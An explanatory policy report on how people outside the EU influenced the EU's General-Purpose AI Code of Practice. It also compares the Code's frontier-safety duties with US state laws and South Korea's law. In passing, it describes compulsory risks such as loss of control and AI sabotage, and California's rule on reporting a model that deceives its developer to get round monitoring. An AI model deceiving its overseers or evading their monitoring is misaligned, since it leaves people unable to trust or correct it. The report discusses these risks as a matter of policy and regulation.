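Some harms also show up early outside Europe. Segun and colleagues describe AI-altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI later banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel found cases in which machine translation rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A frontier safety test would probably miss that error because the mistake depends on a language and a setting that testers seldom include.

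The definition of a disaster can also leave out poorer countries. Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for catastrophic harm at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) suggest counting losses of 5% of a country's GDP instead. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, that would be $5 billion. The companies' financial threshold would be at least twice that country's GDP, so AI could ruin its economy without causing enough damage to meet the threshold.

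The AI Act has a similar limit, because it ties systemic risk to a significant impact on the EU market. A Kenyan researcher who finds a dangerous flaw has to show that it could also affect Europe, which she could often do. Ireri and colleagues think unfamiliar African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce uniquely African ones. That would make African test results useful to the AI Office even if it cared only about Europeans.

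### Has such input changed a test or a rule?

The Frontier Model Forum changed its advice on testing after using the results of the joint language test and a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers. It now advises developers to check automated graders separately in each language and to involve native speakers with technical expertise. Developers don't have to follow this advice, and it is not clear how many do.

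India changed the wording of some voluntary promises when it hosted the AI summit in February 2026. Companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, recognising the need for tests in under-represented languages. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that AI safety in the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries) is closely tied to inclusion and strong institutions.

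No public record shows that an African, Latin American or South Asian participant changed a particular EU rule on general-purpose models. Such a change would be hard to trace, because the drafters of the Code didn't say whose comments they used.

Researchers can produce useful evidence without a government institute. The mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, an African data science platform, asked people across the continent to make language models misbehave. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, of which 4,216 passed the checks, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The accepted attempts form a set of tests that covers eight African languages and has been public since 29 July 2026, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The AI Office could use the tests now, but companies could also train their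 models to pass them.

### Who should have a say?

The simplest argument for including outsiders is that people should have a say in rules that affect them. For example, a Kenyan user of ChatGPT depends on tests that OpenAI runs partly because of European rules. Okolo and Raji add that the EU's laws tend to spread, so other countries can end up with rules that suit neither their economies nor their regulators. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives more weight to the argument that AI rules have to be global to work, as with climate change or pandemics.

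Being affected by EU rules is a good reason for the EU to listen to someone, but a much weaker reason to give them a vote. The best objection to a vote is that "affected" has no natural limit. American tax law and Chinese export rules affect Kenyans too, and few people think Kenya should help write them. Companies can also use the principle to seek more influence. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argued that model providers deserved a more prominent role than their roughly 4% share of participants suggested, because they are the ones who must follow the Code.

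The EU's legislators answer to European voters. Other countries can pass their own laws, and Nigeria and Kenya both had AI bills before their parliaments in 2025, but a law does little without bargaining power. OpenAI would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Zambia, so if a Zambian law demanded safety tests, OpenAI might withdraw its product from the country. For many countries, influencing a larger regulator may be the only realistic way to influence a frontier developer.

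Sceptics also argue that open processes favour whoever has the most money, and the mix of participants in the Code gives this argument some support. Only 11% represented civil society organisations and nearly half came from industry, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*. A worldwide open call could easily bring in more lobbyists for wealthy companies than researchers from poorer countries.

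But closed processes seem to favour well-funded groups even more. In 2025 business groups had 84% of the meetings with the 13 European Commissioners that Corporate Europe Observatory studied, and civil society had 7.8%, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026). Business outnumbered civil society by almost eleven to one in these private meetings, compared with between four and five to one among the Code's participants. One ratio counts meetings and the other counts participants, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a closed process would mostly help companies. WITNESS, a human rights group, makes a similar complaint in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* about the private talks with industry during the drafting, and wants the Commission to work with civil society and academics on future updates.

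Outsiders therefore have a weak case for a vote but a strong case for being heard, especially when they have evidence that Europeans lack. Treating everyone equally won't be enough to get that evidence, because the people who have it often can't afford to take part.

### What would help, and what would it cost?

Paid places for people from lower-income countries would be cheap. Paying 20 people €1,500 a month for the ten months it took to write the Code would have cost the AI Office €300,000, about 3% of what it set aside for outside help with testing. The African Observatory on Responsible AI asked the UN for something similar in the UN's AI talks, including travel money and meetings in African cities. There is little direct evidence on how effective paid places are in AI rule-making, so the AI Office would do best to start small. It could also adopt the Observatory's proposal to report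 publicly whose input shaped the final decisions, which would cost almost nothing and make the results easier to judge.

Longer consultations cause delay rather than expense. Two extra weeks for each of the Code's three drafts would have added six weeks to a text that was already late. Short deadlines may explain the drop in comments on the third draft, but large companies would use the extra time too. Translated summaries might help more people with less delay. French, Spanish and Portuguese are already official EU languages, so the Commission's translators could make a draft easier to read in Senegal, Mexico and Mozambique.

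A regional representative would cost little more than one salary. Wiaterek and colleagues propose that the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries set up in 2025, create an expert group that could speak for the region abroad. The AI Board can already invite outside experts case by case, so the EU wouldn't have to change the law. But one person can't speak for 54 countries with very different needs. A representative chosen by governments might also repeat their focus on development and have little to say about frontier models.

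Joint testing has the best evidence. The language exercise found weaknesses that English tests would have missed, and it let Kenya take part without having to build an institute like Britain's. The main costs are translators, human graders and computing power. Ireri and colleagues suggest reducing them with free software, shared methods and tiered testing. The EU already takes part in the network, so it could pay for more languages or invite researchers from non-member countries.

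A shared regional institute would be the most expensive of these remedies and could achieve the most. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African institute that would secure the computing power to test frontier models, advise local regulators and represent the continent in international discussions. If the African Union's 55 members split the average budget of $10 million equally, each would pay about $182,000. The total would be one six-thousandth of the $60 billion AI fund that African governments announced in 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues prefer to begin with a regional task force, because building up national bodies can take two years or more. Orembo was still arguing for a regional institute in July 2026.

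Galdon Clavell and Magaard would rather see development banks and charities require independent audits of the AI systems they fund. They object that safety institutes study frontier models and ignore the systems already used to decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. For most people in these regions, such audits would probably do more good than research on frontier models. But audits would give African researchers little to offer the AI Office on frontier models, so a government that can fund only audits or frontier research may have to choose between protecting its citizens now and gaining influence in Brussels.

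## How much have outsiders changed the EU's frontier safety rules?

People outside the EU have influenced the Code's Safety and Security chapter mainly by supplying ideas for its drafters to build on. Companies and governments had already agreed on the basic approach in texts outside EU law, and the drafters named several of these as sources. Two Canadians also helped lead the drafting, but there is no public record of which passages they wrote.

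There is much less evidence that comments from outside the EU changed particular rules. Public documents don't link any change in the safety framework, the list of compulsory risks or the duty to use outside testers to a named non-EU researcher or campaign group. By contrast, the chairs explained in December 2024 that they had limited the testing duty partly because AI companies objected to it.

### What would prove influence?

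An outsider can influence a rule by providing a precedent for it, drafting it, or arguing for a change, and each kind of influence needs different evidence to establish it.

| Way of influencing a rule | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a model | The drafters name the source, or reuse an unusual phrase or number | Both texts treat the subject in a similar way |
| Drafting | Notes or marked-up versions show who proposed a passage | The person's name is on the cover |
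| Arguing for a change | The drafters explain that they made the change because of a comment | The change came after the comment |

The chapter's security rules are the best example of rules with a documented outside source. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to protect unreleased model weights "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", the third of five security levels in a report by the American think tank RAND. The third draft kept SL3 as a minimum. Under the final text, companies set their own security goal, but it must cover attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This closely matches RAND's description of the attackers SL3 should stop.

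Even evidence this strong doesn't show that the rule would have been different without RAND. The drafters might have written a similar standard themselves, though probably not in nine months.

### The written safety framework

The idea of a written framework was in the first draft, and later versions mostly added detail:

- **First draft, November 2024.** Companies had to sort dangers into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".
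- **Second draft, December 2024.** "Intolerable" became "unacceptable", and companies had to justify where they drew the line. The chairs also suggested numerical targets, such as having an unacceptable tier for 100% of the risks a company identified.
- **Third draft, March 2025.** The targets went. The framework now had to keep risks "within acceptable levels".
- **Final text, July 2025.** The framework must be "state-of-the-art". Its tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. Companies must reassess the framework at least once a year.

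The most likely source for the framework is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In the first draft, the European Commission listed these commitments among its sources, along with the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. That listing documents a link to the draft as a whole, and the shared word "intolerable" is convincing evidence of a link to the framework in particular.

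The link to developers' own policies is weaker. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, both before the Seoul commitments. The drafters mentioned a review of "existing best practices" without naming either company. Their second draft told signatories to take other published frameworks into account, so they clearly knew that such policies existed. But the Code could resemble the policies only because both resemble the Seoul commitments.

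These sources were also partly European. The EU took part in the Seoul summit and the G7 talks, and Mistral, a French company, was one of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments. The EU also gave a regulator the right to see a company's unredacted framework, which the Seoul commitments did not do.

The first draft required companies to explain when a decision to develop or release a model would need input or "require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. The final text dropped this and only requires them to describe whether and how outside input, including from governments, influences such decisions. The Seoul commitments had similarly called for companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. Providers' fear of a "de facto pre-approval regime" may explain the change, although the chairs reported that fear in relation to outside testing.

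Outsiders have also influenced how companies can apply the finished rule. METR, the American evaluator, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the third draft and partly on elements common to developers' policies. It released the sample in English, French and Chinese, and updated it in August 2025 to match the final Code. A company with no framework of its own could start from the sample, although it came too late to be a source for the rule itself.

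### The list of compulsory risks

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft listed six. In the second, the chairs moved automated AI research into the loss-of-control category, which left five. In the third, they removed large-scale illegal discrimination, leaving the four that are in the final text.

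The international sources for the choice of risks are unusually well documented. In the second draft, the chairs said one consideration was whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, and they gave four examples: the G7 code, the interim International AI Safety Report, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD study of future AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the Code's working groups, so the report's contribution is hard to separate from his own as a drafter.

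The drafters could also draw on Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the law's introductory text, which already mentions most of these risks and credits "international approaches" with identifying them. Some of the outside influence therefore probably reached the Code through the Act, which was written first.

OpenAI's 2023 framework may be another source, because it tracked almost the same risks as the Code's final list: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The drafters may have borrowed from it, but they didn't follow OpenAI when it removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. The Code still included manipulation three months later.

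### A campaign that mostly failed

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, argued that the first draft's risk list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). The next two drafts moved further from what CDT wanted. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act mentions discrimination and privacy, yet neither was among the compulsory risks. Discrimination had been on the compulsory list earlier, but privacy was not on it in any draft.

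In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) added that the third draft departed from the International AI Safety Report, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to fundamental rights. This is a good argument, because if the drafters chose risks because international reports recognised them, those reports can't explain why they dropped discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk may explain it better. It covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But weaker models can also help people to manipulate others, so the definition doesn't settle which risks to include.

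In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, Hugging Face repeated its earlier objection to the choice of risks. It welcomed other changes, including more openness about how developers decide to release a model and more attention to past incidents.

The critics didn't get discrimination back on the list, but the final text moved slightly towards their position. The third draft had put such risks in an appendix for "potential consideration". The final chapter requires companies looking for further systemic risks to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. A company can still examine discrimination and conclude that it isn't a systemic risk of its model.

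CDT can't take sole credit for that small improvement. Members of the European Parliament had objected to the third draft, and 5Rights and others had complained about its treatment of child sexual abuse material. Any of them, or all of them together, could have persuaded the chairs.

### The duty to use outside testers

The first draft contained a broad duty to ensure that the AI Office and others did "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The chairs asked participants when such testing was appropriate and who should do it.

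The chairs explained in the second draft that some participants wanted stricter requirements for outside assessment, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified testers and that a requirement might be unnecessary and burdensome. The chairs responded by requiring outside assessment only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. They also made clear that companies could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

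This is the strongest evidence that arguments changed any of the three rules, because the drafters described the objections and how they responded. It shows that companies influenced the text, and many of the providers were American. It doesn't show which company persuaded the chairs, or whether European providers made the same argument.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless a model was sufficiently safe. The practical difference between the two drafts is smaller than the wording suggests, since both required outside assessment of a model that might add new risks.

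The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, is narrower in one way. It requires model evaluations by outsiders, whereas the third draft covered risk assessments more generally, which could include checking whether a company had reasoned sensibly from its test results. The duty also moved from its own commitment to an appendix. But the final chapter sets detailed conditions for treating a model as similarly safe, so a company can't escape the duty with a vague comparison.

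Researchers who test models after release had mixed results too. The second draft included a suggested target of giving them access within 30 days of a formal request, but the final text has no such deadline. However, the final text lets a company delay publication of their findings by only 30 business days in most cases, down from 60 days in the second draft.

Outside testing had foreign precedents. The Seoul commitments mentioned external evaluations, and the British and American safety institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model that December. The drafters referred in general terms to standards and metrics from safety institutes, which makes foreign influence plausible, but they don't appear to have credited either institute with the outside testing duty, and no link is documented.

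The second draft allowed for foreign testers. Government bodies could act as assessors, and the chairs noted that they had not required assessors to be resident in the EU. The chairs also raised the possibility of "mutual recognition" of results between countries, but the final chapter doesn't set this up, so a test by the British institute doesn't automatically meet the EU's requirements.

### What did the non-EU drafters contribute?

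The nine people who led the safety chapter had more direct control over its wording than anyone who commented on it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, introduced several of them by their links to British and American institutions. Those links are evidence of the experience they brought, but not of what they wrote.

The chairs' division of work makes it harder to credit the two Canadians, Bengio and Nitarshan Rajkumar, with the outside testing duty. They led the group on technical safeguards, while outside testing was handled by the governance group, which neither of them led. But the chairs worked closely across the groups and published each draft jointly, so either of them may well have influenced the duty. Only notes, marked-up drafts or interviews could show whether they did.

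Their independence also makes "non-EU influence" harder to identify. A Canadian who proposes a rule because European participants asked for it isn't bringing in a Canadian position, and an Italian at Oxford might bring in a method that her British colleagues developed. For this chapter, an idea's origin is therefore more useful to know than its author's nationality.

### Why can't the public trace more of the changes?

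Most of the written submissions are not public. The public ones tend to come from organisations that publish their views anyway, such as campaign groups, so they are a poor guide to what companies and individual academics asked for.

Many participants also wanted the same things, which makes it hard to tell how much outsiders changed the rules. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, called compulsory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure and defended it against growing industry opposition. An American evaluator who asked for the same rule might have helped to save it, or might equally have repeated a point many others had already made.

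The chairs explained some changes but did not say who had asked for them. The explanatory boxes in the second draft refer to "providers", "respondents" and "other stakeholders", without giving names or countries. When the third draft came out, the European Commission attributed the improvements to feedback in general. The final chapter has no explanatory boxes, so the changes made after March 2025 are the hardest to trace.

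It is also hard to prove that an outsider's suggestion failed to persuade the chairs. In December 2024, the chairs warned that they might not have reached some unchanged passages yet. A researcher whose suggestion is missing from the final text can't tell whether the chairs rejected it, ran out of time or never read it.

The AI Office could make this question much easier to answer. The feedback form for the first draft, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked participants for their type of organisation, their working groups and the section they were commenting on, so sorting the replies by type of organisation and topic should be fairly simple. If the AI Office also published each respondent's country and a short reason for every major change, researchers could compare what Europeans and non-Europeans had asked for. It would have to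 let people withhold confidential material, and some companies might write less frankly, but even a summary by country would help.

### Where can outsiders influence the rules next?

The AI Office must decide how open the next round will be. The first regular review of the Code is due by about July 2027, and it is unclear whether a revision had begun by December 2026.

| Opening | Who decides | How people outside the EU can take part |
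|---|---|---|
| Review of the Code | The AI Office and AI Board review it; signatories choose whether to sign a new version | Companies through the Signatory Taskforce; the three EEA EFTA states, Ukraine and Moldova as Board observers; others by invitation |
| AI Office guidance | The Commission | Anyone eligible under a public consultation or call; signatories also through the Taskforce |
| Information that companies must consider | The AI Office, the Scientific Panel and bodies the Office endorses | Third-country panel members; safety institutes if the Office endorses their network |
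| The "state of the art" | Companies first, with the AI Office checking | Any researcher who publishes a better method |

The European Commission says that a review of the Code can respond to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and that the AI Office may propose a faster procedure for updates. This would help the Code keep up with AI agents, but it could also leave small organisations even less time to comment. Hugging Face welcomed the third draft's appendix of recommendations on reviewing and updating the Code, but the final chapter doesn't include one, so outsiders have no procedure in the text to rely on.

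Guidelines from the AI Office may come sooner than the review and affect more companies, including those that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta. In a note to the second draft of the Code, the Office suggested that parts of the risk list might fit better in its guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same for every provider. A consultation on those guidelines could be a better opportunity than the review for a group that wants discrimination treated as a systemic risk.

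Safety institutes have a more unusual way to influence how signatories identify risks. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, as an example. If the Office endorsed the network, every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to consider a joint warning by British, Kenyan and Singaporean testers. There is no obvious public record that the Office has endorsed it.

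Individual researchers can influence how companies run tests without waiting for either body. The chapter requires companies to use test methods that are at least state-of-the-art, which it defines as going "beyond best practice". If a team in Nairobi publishes a clearly better way to test safeguards in Swahili, companies may have to use it where the language matters to the risk, without any change to the Code. The team's main difficulty would be persuading the companies and the AI Office that its method is better.

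## Have other countries adopted the EU's approach to frontier models?

South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) now have laws on frontier models that share some duties with the EU's rules, but there is little sign that their legislators took those duties from the Code. The EU's effect is easier to see in companies' documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a single document to satisfy California's law and other frontier rules. Both documents now cover harmful manipulation, a risk on the EU's list but not on California's.

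The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is known as the "Brussels effect", a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. A global company may follow an EU rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, or another country may copy the rule into its own law. Either can happen without the other, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. For example, a company may apply an EU rule in Kenya even if Kenya has no such law. Chatham House expected the Code to have a global impact, but noted that how far other countries will copy the EU on AI is "hotly debated".

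### Do companies follow the EU's rules everywhere?

The clearest example comes from a different part of the AI Act, Article 50, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic signed a separate code of practice on this requirement and is marking Claude's output for users worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026). Claude's text carries an invisible watermark, and its image files carry signed data about their origin. The European rule therefore also affects what users receive in countries such as Brazil. Marking all output is also practical because Anthropic can't know where a customer will publish a text.

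Safety documents are harder to classify because a single document can draw on both EU and Californian rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official safety framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Its four categories of risk match the Code's. The scale of harm it uses, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, closely follows California's law.

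Manipulation is the best test of the EU's influence, because none of the three state laws seems to list it as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks before the final Code appeared, but covers the subject again in its 2026 framework. Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and by July 2026 the company had added harmful manipulation. Its separate voluntary policy sets no threshold for manipulation, which suggests that Anthropic made the addition to meet a legal requirement.

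Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). That version added harmful manipulation too. Google may have had its own reasons, but three of the leading developers now cover a risk that the EU, unlike the American states, insists they address.

The change may be greater on paper than in practice. In its framework, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets risk tiers only for the other three risks. The company prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. The unredacted version that the AI Office receives may contain more detail.

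OpenAI also limits some of its promises to the EU. It commits to updating its safety report when something undermines its reasons for accepting a risk, but only for models covered by the AI Act. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and an American company for complying with California's law. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, describes how its practices fit the Code but doesn't promise to apply the EU commitments elsewhere. Users in other countries still benefit from the tests if they get the same model, but their governments can't enforce the promises.

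The Commission thinks the Code reaches beyond the EU market. In April 2026 it was talking to Anthropic about the company's models, including cybersecurity models that were not yet available in the EU. Its spokesman said that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). Someone outside the EU could use such a model to attack a European hospital, so the Commission has good reason to ask, even though a company could object that the Act covers only models on the EU market.

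Anthropic and OpenAI were already writing safety frameworks in 2023, so the practice did not originate with the EU. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* describes the Code as reinforcing measures the company already had. The main effect of the EU's law may be to stop companies from dropping their policies. Anthropic made this argument about California's law, saying it would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows.

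### What do the other frontier laws require?

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois passed its own law in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
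|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Closely follows the other two states |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Full version goes to the AI Office | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it |
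| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent model tests before release, with exceptions | Developer explains how it uses third parties | Same as California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

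All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's higher threshold leaves out many models that the EU covers. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above the EU's threshold but below California's, while Grok-3 is above both. The penalties differ even more. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

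California mainly holds companies to their own promises. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no minimum level of safety for models. The developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, must have a state-of-the-art framework and may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable.

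The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach. It argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The Code avoids part of this problem because what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes as methods improve. But the AI Office needs enough expertise to judge which methods qualify, whereas California's attorney general can compare a company's conduct with what it has published.

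The main new duty comes from Illinois, where large developers must hire an independent third party each year from 2028 to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with California, New York and parts of the AI Act, which it says generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. This understates what the Code requires, since it already has outsiders test models. But testing looks for dangerous abilities in a model, while an audit checks whether the developer followed its own procedures, so a developer could pass either check and fail the other.

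South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks more like the EU's Act because it also covers high-impact uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. Large foreign companies need a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

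### Did lawmakers take these duties from the Code?

California and South Korea are unlikely to have copied the Code, given the timing. South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, seven months before the Code was final. Lawmakers could have borrowed from the AI Act, but only early drafts of the Code existed then.

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required safety protocols and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, before the EU had published the first draft of the Code. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gave the same account in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*,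 as did one of its sponsors, Encode AI (2025), in a press release. The compute threshold came from a 2023 order by President Biden, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

The Code and California's SB 53 resemble each other partly because they share sources. SB 53's opening findings describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice. The committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped lead work on the Code. No public record appears to show a California legislator taking a particular duty from the Code.

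California's final law also gives US federal rules more weight than EU rules. It allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, but has no such option for EU rules. When the state reviews its thresholds, it must consider international standards, but it must match a federal definition where it can.

Other US states have openly copied California's SB 53. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then amended its own law to match parts of it, adopting California's $500 million revenue test and cutting maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois senators said they had modelled their law on the other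 two, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model.

### Which countries have chosen another course?

Japan and the United Kingdom work with the EU on testing methods but have not copied its rules. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use. It lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. In August 2025, Chatham House named the UK as a country resisting "a rush to regulate".

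Okolo and Raji warn that EU rules can suit other countries badly, and the rules on frontier models bear this out for lower-income countries. Even the AI Office seems short of staff to enforce them. A country with two AI officials in its ministry could copy the duties into law but couldn't check whether companies met them. It might also have no local developer above the threshold, and foreign developers could leave instead of complying.

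California's approach may help a Kenyan ministry more than a copy of the EU's AI Act would. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so an official in Nairobi can read them for free. The frameworks won't show how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili. A short Kenyan law requiring developers to report this would provide information that neither California nor the EU does, but Kenya would still need a way to enforce it.

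### What does a country gain by passing its own law?

A government that passes its own law no longer needs the EU to invite it to take part in governing frontier models. If the law's requirements differ slightly from the EU's, companies have to deal with both, and may prefer to follow the stricter rule everywhere or ask the two regulators to agree on one.

California, which legislated first, set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. New York matched California on revenue and moved closer to it on penalties, but kept its own 72-hour deadline. Illinois drew on both laws and chose 72 hours, so two of the three states now use New York's deadline.

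New York's deadline could also speed up reports to the EU without any change to the Code. For example, a company might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach caused by an AI agent to both New York and the AI Office. The Code allows five days, but once the company has written its report for New York on day three, it gains little by delaying its report to the AI Office, and the delay would be awkward to explain.

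But companies can manage with different reporting deadlines. OpenAI's framework describes a single process for investigating incidents, after which the company checks which laws apply and reports by each law's deadline. The framework doesn't commit the company to meeting the shortest deadline everywhere, so a small difference between deadlines puts little pressure on anyone to align them.

Differences in what counts as an incident may matter more. In California, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have counted. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm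 done, so a Californian agency could receive a report that the AI Office has no clear right to. That gives the EU a good reason to copy California's rule on deception when it next reviews the Code, though there is no public sign that it plans to.

The EU's AI Office would not necessarily see an incident report filed in California or New York. California's law allows the state to share reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. New York's new AI office may share them with "other governmental entities", but it is unclear whether that includes foreign ones. Both states will publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

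New York's influence on Illinois is well documented, while its influence on the EU is only plausible. Smaller countries would find it harder to influence other states or the EU, because companies can more easily leave their markets. Even California's position is insecure, since a federal law could override SB 53.

### Can a country sign up to the Code?

At the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026, the moderator of a session on the Code said that its safety chapters "are probably standards to which other countries can sign up to". Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) doesn't name the moderator, and its automatic transcript is not an official record. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, said he hoped the Code would become a reference point. Neither remark is a formal offer, and the Commission does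 not appear to have made one.

A country has no legal way to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code turns model providers' duties under the AI Act into specific measures (OECD policy database, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice*, 2026). Kenya, for example, has no such duties unless it develops a model itself and offers it in the EU, so its signature would otherwise have no effect under the Act.

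A government could still use the Code domestically by passing a law that treats companies following the safety chapter as meeting national requirements, much as California can do with federal rules on incidents. It could also buy AI services only from signatories, which would not require a new regulator. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein will probably take on the duties underlying the Code through the EEA Agreement, and candidate countries will have to adopt them before joining the EU.

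A country that refers to the Code in its own law must choose between a fixed version and whichever version is current. A reference to the July 2025 text will go out of date when the EU revises the Code. Following every new version would in effect let the AI Office and the signatories rewrite part of the country's law, and the country would have no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss the Code. A government considering this could ask for something in return, such as a confidentiality arrangement that would let its regulator read the safety reports companies send to the AI Office.
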